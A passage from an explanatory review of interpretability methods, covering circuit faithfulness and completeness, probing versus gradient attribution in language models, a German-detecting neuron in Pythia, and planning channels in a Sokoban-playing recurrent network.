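- Completeness: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(G\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small. If removing $K$ hurts the circuit much more than the network, something outside the circuit is doing the same job.
- Minimality: for every unit $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other units in the circuit for which $|F(G\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(G\setminus K)|$ is large. In other words, every unit matters at least once some others are gone.

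Checking every subset is impractical for a large circuit. Arora and colleagues use a simpler version from earlier work, which compares scores with the score $F(\varnothing)$ when every unit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F(G)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{F(M\setminus G)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The name is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit. The formula covers only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit.

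The four-channel network from the previous section, which outputs the sign of $(C+D)/2$, shows why all three criteria are necessary. The score is its accuracy, which is 84.1% for the whole network and 50% with every channel ablated.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness score | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A,B\}$, the best pair for a probe | 0 | 1 | No |
| $\{C\}$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
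| $\{C,D\}$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $\{A,C,D\}$ | 1 | 0 | No |

$\{C\}$ is perfectly faithful, yet the network works just as well without it. $\{C,D\}$ passes the minimality test even though ablating $C$ alone has no effect, because $C$ becomes essential once $D$ is ablated.

The same difficulty arose in GPT-2 Small. The whole model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong name, and Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of that difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was at least as faithful. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

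The full circuit looked complete when researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the most damaging subsets and found one whose removal left the circuit's score and the model's score 3.09 apart, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore a good but incomplete account of one narrow task.

### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

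*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich, Gurnee and Nanda, 2023) is the clearest example of moving from a probe to a circuit. The study uses the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. EleutherAI saved many checkpoints while training this model, so the researchers could track how both the probe score and the ablation effect changed over time.

For each neuron, they recorded 10,000 activations on German parliamentary text and 10,000 on English. They trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 of these and tested it on the rest. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 of 0.97. English was the only other language tested, so this neuron may respond to German specifically or to any text that isn't English.

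The probes found 229 neurons that had an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. When Quirke and colleagues ablated them one at a time, most ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. Neuron 669 had the largest effect. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the fully trained model's loss on German by more than 10%. This ablation gives later layers the value they would normally receive for English, so it does more than remove information.

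To find out how the neuron affects the output, Quirke and colleagues separated its direct effect from its indirect effect through later layers. Let $n$ be the neuron's normal activation, $n'$ its ablated value, and $r(n)$ the activations of all later components when the neuron has value $n$. If the model's loss is $L(n,r(n))$, the effects are

$$\text{total}=L(n',r(n'))-L(n,r(n)),$$
$$\text{direct}=L(n',r(n))-L(n,r(n)),$$
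$$\text{indirect}=L(n,r(n'))-L(n,r(n)).$$

They measure the direct effect by ablating the neuron while holding the later components at their normal activations. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the neuron's own contribution to the output and giving the later components the activations they have after the ablation. Both effects were large on German text.

The output weights explain the direct effect. Quirke and colleagues compared 188 frequent German tokens with 188 frequent English ones, leaving out tokens common in both languages. The neuron strongly raises the logits of the German tokens and has almost no direct effect on those of the English ones.

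Because of the indirect effect, they searched for German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that the model normally predicts well but predicts much worse when the neuron is ablated, with more of the damage coming from the indirect effect than from the direct one. They then placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German. This kept the context German but removed any meaning that might have helped the model predict the trigram's ending. On the 189 trigrams they kept, ablating the neuron in the trained model more than doubled the loss, mostly through later layers.

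In the circuit Quirke and colleagues describe, earlier layers detect German and activate neuron 669. Later layers recognise the start of a common German sequence and predict its next token, but only if neuron 669 is active. The researchers call these sequences contextual n-grams (an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens). The ablation is good evidence for the dependence on neuron 669, because the model predicts the ending of the trigram much less well even though the trigram's tokens are still there.

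Some of the circuit remains unclear. The researchers chose the trigrams for their dependence on the neuron, so the size of the effect is not typical of German phrases, and they acknowledge that the neuron may contribute to other circuits. They also note that the n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. The later part of the circuit is therefore a function of several layers rather than a list of units whose faithfulness one could measure. They report much more about what the neuron changes than about what activates it.

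### What the German probe would have missed

The probe alone would have given a misleading picture of how the neuron developed. The neuron's F1 had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. For much of training, the neuron indicated German almost as well as it ever would, but the rest of the model made little use of it.

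The model also learned to predict the German trigrams early, around checkpoint 10, at first without neuron 669. It gradually came to depend on the neuron, but this did not noticeably improve its predictions. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence reduces interference. Many n-grams probably share neurons, so requiring a German context could prevent unrelated text from partly activating a German n-gram. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

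The probe would have missed the later layers. They continue particular phrases when the text is German, and the probe's labels mark only whether the text is German. A researcher could build a probe for one of the trigrams, but only after learning from the ablation which trigrams to look for.

### Finding circuits without a probe

Attribution methods start from the model's output and estimate how much each unit contributed to it. They need no labels for concepts inside the network. Arora and colleagues used this approach to find the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B that the first section described.

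Each example in their training set is a pair of sentences that differ in the number of the subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the two verbs. For a neuron with activation $v(x)$ on the original sentence and $v(x')$ on its partner, the attribution is

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

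If $m$ were a linear function of the activation, this would be exactly the change in $m$ from replacing $v(x')$ with $v(x)$. A transformer is far from linear, so a plain gradient can be misleading. Their method, RelP (relevance patching), computes gradients as if the attention weights, the normaliser's scale and part of the nonlinearity were fixed at their values for that input. Where two activations are multiplied together, it also halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice. One backward pass then scores every neuron.

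In the four-channel network, the quantity before the sign is $(C+D)/2$. Its gradient is $\tfrac12$ for $C$ and $D$, and 0 for $A$ and $B$. A single attribution pass therefore finds both copies, whereas the best two-unit probe selects $A$ and $B$, which don't affect the output. However, a gradient describes small changes around the current input, so attribution would probably give a low score to a backup that becomes active only when something else fails.

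Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs and tested circuits of the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. An older method, integrated gradients, needed ten backward passes and found less compact neuron circuits. With RelP, neuron circuits were as small as SAE feature circuits with similar performance, which weakens the case for training an SAE before tracing a circuit.

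A circuit also includes the connections between its neurons. Arora and colleagues computed neuron-to-neuron attributions among the top 1,000 neurons and found that about 10% of the possible connections were enough for a faithfulness above 80%.

Arora and colleagues' second case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Attribution from the model's five highest logits selected 257 neurons. An automatic system wrote a short description of what activates each neuron, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital".

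The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions, and in most cases this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is stronger evidence that the neuron has a consistent role than the test on one question. The evidence that the six groups describe the whole circuit is weaker, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons partly because they were easy to interpret.

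Interpreting all the neurons by hand is impractical. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates this stage. It traces a circuit by the same method, records an attribution profile for each neuron, groups neurons with similar profiles and writes a description of each group.

### What a probe adds to attribution

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, while attribution finds neurons that researchers must then describe. To learn whether a model represents gender in a person's name, a researcher can build labelled examples and get a held-out score for each neuron. Attribution answers this question only if gender affects the output under study. The descriptions given to neurons found by attribution can also be plausible but wrong. The "state" group may be an example, since changing it did not have the expected effect.

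A probe's examples also cover many contexts. The German probe used 20,000 activations, so a neuron that mattered in only one sentence could not have scored well. Attribution on a single prompt cannot rule out such a neuron.

However, a probe cannot find units for a concept that nobody has labelled, and it reads only one layer at a time. The six "state" neurons in the Dallas circuit are in five layers, from layer 0 to layer 21, so a single probe could find at most two of them. Probing each layer in turn might find all six, but it would not show how they are connected.

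A researcher can also combine the two methods by tracing backwards from a probed neuron, using its activation in place of the logits.

### Do neuron circuits recur across examples?

A circuit for a task should contain mostly the same units from one example to the next, and it should matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, logic, science questions and Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence with the right name.

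They built circuits from components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and, separately, from single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attributions. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these sets. They used two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG, which is based on integrated gradients.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
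|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur across examples but are hardly specific to a task, because circuits for different tasks share most of their MLP layers. Ablating a neuron circuit mainly damages its own task, but most of the neurons with high attributions on one example do not recur in half of the others.

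The exception is the name task, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A likely reason is that the model moves names mainly through attention heads, as GPT-2 Small does, but Li and Subramani did not establish this.

The low overlap between examples is partly due to the size of these sets. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so 10% is at least 22,900 neurons per example, over 100 times as many as in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits. Many of these neurons probably have little influence. Set size cannot fully explain the low overlap, because neurons recurred much less than components at every size Li and Subramani tried, down to 1%. The tasks also matter, since Arora and colleagues' sentences follow four fixed templates, which makes it easier for the same neurons to recur.

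Given these results, probing is useful because it looks for neurons that recur across examples, which are rare in circuits built one example at a time. A neuron that separates German from English over thousands of passages, for instance, recurs almost by definition.

The circuit found also depends heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 16% of their combined neurons. For components, the overlap was 23%, lower than the 56% between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Both methods can find neurons whose ablation harms performance on the task, so passing an ablation test does not show that a circuit is unique or the best one.

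### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can differ even when the model performs the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a model must copy a token from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

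The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with tokens in the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions from the same range gave different circuits.

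These negative results would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these models.

They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can exaggerate its accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those outside the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

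Makou and colleagues studied components rather than neurons, so their results do not show that the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits are interchangeable. But the results do suggest testing whether neurons selected on one set of examples also support correct answers on another. If these neurons do, low overlap between the neurons selected on each set is only weak evidence that the model solves the two sets differently.

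### Eleven neurons for the word "eat"

Neuron circuits can be much smaller in a model designed to keep them small. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on any token. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98.

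The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it could reproduce the prediction, which took eleven neurons. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", others to hunger or to a named character, and those in later layers promote verbs and "eat" itself. When they set the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, while verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

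The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness score of 0.2, where 0 is ideal. Here both scores are ratios to the probability the full model gives "eat". With only the 11 neurons left in the MLP layers, the model gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93. With those 11 set to zero and the others intact, the probability is still about 0.20, so other neurons also support the prediction.

The circuit is small in large part because of the model's design. If the prompt's ten words are ten tokens, at most 400 neuron activations are non-zero across the five layers, so there are few candidates. The researchers also selected and tested the circuit on the same prompt, so the faithfulness score does not show whether these neurons would predict "eat" in another story about a hungry character. They repeated the extraction on 15 more prompts, fitting a separate circuit to each. In 14 cases, 50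 neurons or fewer reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12, so small circuits are common in this model.

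## From selected channels to a planning circuit in a game-playing network

Researchers have traced a more complete circuit in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban than in the language models above. Each of the network's units is a channel that forms a map of the game board. Researchers can see what a channel responds to by looking at its map, then read from the weights how one map changes another.

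### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here are 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 such levels. Its design, DRC(3,3), comes from earlier work by Guez and others. The network is recurrent, so it carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one move to the next. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about one fiftieth as many as the smallest language model that Gurnee and colleagues probed.

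The training was model-free, meaning that the network received rewards for its play but no model of the rules and no search procedure. The network solves 99% of ordinary levels and 77% of medium-difficulty ones. Giving it six extra steps to process the starting position before it moves raises the medium-level rate by 4.7 percentage points. This suggests that it uses the extra time to plan, but does not show where in the network the plan is.

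The layers use small 3-by-3 filters and keep the grid the same size as the board. Each channel therefore has one number per square, which mostly reflects what is happening at or near that square. The network also multiplies and squashes the hidden state one entry at a time, which makes the channels a privileged basis.

### Good predictions and weak control

Taufeeque and colleagues first trained linear probes with an $L_1$ penalty. For each square, the box-direction probe predicts which way a box will next leave that square, or that none will. The agent-direction probe does the same for the agent, the piece that the network moves. Both take 192 numbers from all three layers at that square as input. Two further probes predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next.

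To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the hidden state $h$ during play. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for a chosen direction, the smallest edit that raises the probe's score for that direction to at least $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h+\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha-p\cdot h)}{\|p\|_2^2}\,p.$$

For the direction probes, they also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the alternative choices worked.

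| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, yet editing along the next-box probe has less effect. All the probes predict something about the future, but only the box-direction probe gives strong control over it.

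This is probably because box movements determine most of the rest of the plan. A box's route determines where the agent must stand for each push. In small test levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent followed box directions where available and used agent directions as secondary guidance. An edit to the agent's direction therefore competes with an unchanged box plan. They offer no comparable explanation for the next-box and next-target probes, which may read by-products of the plan that later computations hardly use.

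Even the box-direction edits failed about half the time on average. Many of the failed edits were for pushes that would have trapped a box, for instance against a wall. The edits also changed the activations at only one square, so those at other squares still contained the old plan.

A network can have a consistent behaviour without a linear signal that marks it. Early in a level, for example, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box. Six extra thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of these circles, which suggests that the network uses the circles to gain time. But a probe for whether the agent is currently circling failed, with an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

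### Ninety-six channels, labelled by eye

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network and looked for the plan in individual channels. They found the channels by manually inspecting all 96 and did not fit a sparse probe.

| Group | What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
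| Agent movement | The same for the agent | 10 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, across the whole board | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups together contain the 59 path channels. A path channel for "box right" is active on every square from which a box will later move right. Some channels cover about the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times.

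Labelling by eye can produce mistakes, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels with a regression that predicted each channel's activation from the current board and the network's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 66%, compared with 21% when the regression used only the current board. For the unlabelled channels, the figures were 40% and 16%, so those channels also seem to carry some information about future moves.

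They also built an automatic method close to a one-unit probe. It scores every channel by how well it predicts each kind of future movement and assigns a label if the AUC is above 0.95. On the original network, it recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four networks trained from other random starting points. The same types of channel recur across networks, though the individual channels need not match.

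The 2024 study already suggested that single channels might be enough to predict the next move. One channel predicted "left" with an F1 of 85.1%, compared with 85.0% for a probe on all the channels and 76.2% for the best SAE feature. For "right", the figures were 91.7%, 92.2% and 85.8%. These channels were later found to be in the pooled-next-action group.

A sparse probe would have given each candidate set of channels a held-out score before anyone chose a label. There are only 142,880 ways to choose three channels from 96, so a probe could have been fitted to every set. Comparing scores at $k=1$ and $k=2$ could also have shown whether a short-range and a long-range channel predict better together than two short-range ones.

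But a small probe would have missed much of the mechanism. Six channels represent box movement for "down", and a one-unit probe would select only one of them, though repeated pruning could recover the others. Many channels are also displaced from the true position by a square or two, so the probe would need to read neighbouring squares. Otherwise, an informative channel could look uninformative.

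### Erasing the plan and changing it

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan over time, using a form of zero ablation that removes only long-term information. At each step, they set a channel's stored value from earlier steps to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the latest observation and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the board, but it could no longer carry its part of the plan from one step to the next.

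| Channels ablated | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row matters most because it compares groups of equal size. Removing stored information from 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as removing it from the 37 others. This supports the division into two groups but does not test the individual labels. The 10.5% drop for the other channels means they also store something useful.

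Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more specific test of the labels on 10,000 moves. They edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action, and counted how often it did.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
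| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, since these channels feed the final layers that choose the move. These scores show how the network carries out a plan, not where it forms one.

Agent-movement channels are the exception among the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, but their test also included box pushes. Testing only moves without a push would show whether this accounts for the whole gap.

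They attribute the lower probe scores to the probes putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Haufe and colleagues described this problem, and it fits the large gap for agent movement, though the gap for boxes is under four points. The probe figures are the best-case results from 2024 and come from hard levels, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

### A plan growing across the board

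The connections between the listed channels show how they work together as a mechanism. The weights from one channel to another form a 3-by-3 grid called a kernel. The kernel determines how much the first channel's value at a square adds to the second channel at that square and its neighbours.

Taufeeque and colleagues could read these kernels fairly directly because one part of the network matters little. The hidden state depends on a second memory, the cell state, which they replaced with its average $\mu$ to get

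$$h\approx o\odot\tanh(\mu+i\odot j).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each of $i$, $j$ and $o$ is a squashed sum of kernels applied to the board, another layer's hidden state and the layer's own previous hidden state. Averaging the cell state reduced performance by 21%, while averaging $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the network unable to solve any level.

A simplified example shows how the kernels build a route. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7. Let $r_s$ be the "box right" channel at square $s$. The finished plan should be active on squares 1 to 6, because the box moves right from each of them. The rule for an update is

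$$r_s\leftarrow\begin{cases}1&\text{if } r_{s-1}+r_s+r_{s+1}-2b_s>0\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $b_s=1$ on the target, on walls and on the square behind the box, and 0 elsewhere. The term $r_{s-1}$ extends the route forward from the box, and $r_{s+1}$ extends it backward from the target.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
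| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The starting values come from kernels that detect the box and the target. After one update, the route has grown by one square from each end, and after two updates the ends meet. Extending the route from the box alone would take five updates. The route does not extend onto the target because $b_7$ cancels the contribution from square 6.

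The trained network has all these parts, but with continuous values instead of zeros and ones. Its plan extension kernels push activity one square forwards or backwards along a channel's direction. This also helps explain why the network has several channels per direction, since copies in different layers let a route grow by several squares before a single move.

Other kernels handle turns, for example by passing activity from "box down" to "box right". They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

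In one level, a box can reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appear by the second tick, with similar activations on the box's square. The short-range channels for different directions inhibit each other there, and by the end of the second step "down" dominates. The kernels then spread this choice along the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two directions to zero in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

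The network then turns the chosen route into a move. An agent-movement channel copies the "box down" route one square higher, where the agent has to stand to push the box down. The grid-next-action channels pick out the entry at the agent's square, the pooled-next-action channels spread it over the board, and the final layers convert it into an action.

The same kernels can undo a route. When a route runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative there, and the kernels carry the negative values back along the route until another direction can take over. The researchers tested this on 512 levels by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for long-range channels and 49% for short-range ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-range channels have other uses.

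### Predictions from the mechanism

The kernels suggest that the network usually takes the shortest route because that route connects first, rather than because the network compares lengths. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues inserted partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares into the hidden state, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. A probe for the shorter route would probably do well on ordinary levels without revealing this.

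The mechanism also suggested a fix for large boards. In the 2024 study, the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, even after researchers replaced its fixed-size final layers. On large boards, the path activations fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

The account is incomplete. The clean extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from them, often by a shift or an extra square. The account doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the route. The researchers also didn't run the described circuit with everything else ablated, so its faithfulness, in the sense of the previous section, is unknown.

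### A separately trained Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed another network of the same design, trained on 8-by-8 boards. Their probes for agent and box movements also predicted well. Probes that read a 3-by-3 patch did only slightly better than probes that read one square, so this network too holds its plan square by square. Decoded plans improved over 15 extra ticks, and pictures of them show routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. The path-channel study found kernels that do exactly this. (The agreement is not wholly independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers.)

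Their interventions seem to contradict the 2024 results. When they added the probes' weight vectors to the hidden activations, the agent took a longer walking route in 90% to 99% of tests, depending on the layer, but pushed a box along a longer route in only 56% to 81%. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, edits aimed at the box's route worked far better than edits aimed at the agent's.

The choice of levels probably explains much of the difference. In the walking tests, the agent has to reach a separate region before it can push anything, and agent-movement channels should matter during that walk. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares and repeated the edits over many moves, on levels they designed by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues sampled moves from standard levels, and many of those moves presumably involved pushes.

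The papers disagreed more about search. Bush and colleagues interpreted the changing plans as evidence that the network evaluates and revises alternatives. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans, partly because no probe could find those values. The path-channel study moves closer to Bush and colleagues' view, because it found competing routes and a way to choose between them. The network chooses by activation strength, which doesn't correspond to a route's expected reward.

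*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) later applied agent-movement probes to related Sokoban models and found that a two-layer model starts with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but catches up within a few moves.

### Why Sokoban is easier than language

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the published results. Their system recovered about 8 of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings on average. It did better on the probing findings than on those about interventions or how plans form, and it missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. Other AI systems recovered far fewer findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe at the start.

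Even so, choosing concepts is much easier here than in a language model. Researchers can use the rules to draw up a short list of concepts, such as the direction of the next push from a square, and can get every label from a recording of the game. Nobody has a comparable list for text. Researchers can also build levels with exactly two routes, whereas it is hard to write two passages that differ in only one concept.

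The network is small enough for a person to inspect every channel. Its channels also seem to mix fewer concepts than a language model's neurons do. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden state, every interpretable feature they found already existed as a single channel.

The spatial layout helps most with tracing connections. A kernel applies the same weights at every square, so one 3-by-3 grid can describe how a route grows anywhere on the board. Attention in a transformer has no such fixed pattern, and a neuron's index doesn't indicate what it represents or which neurons it interacts with.
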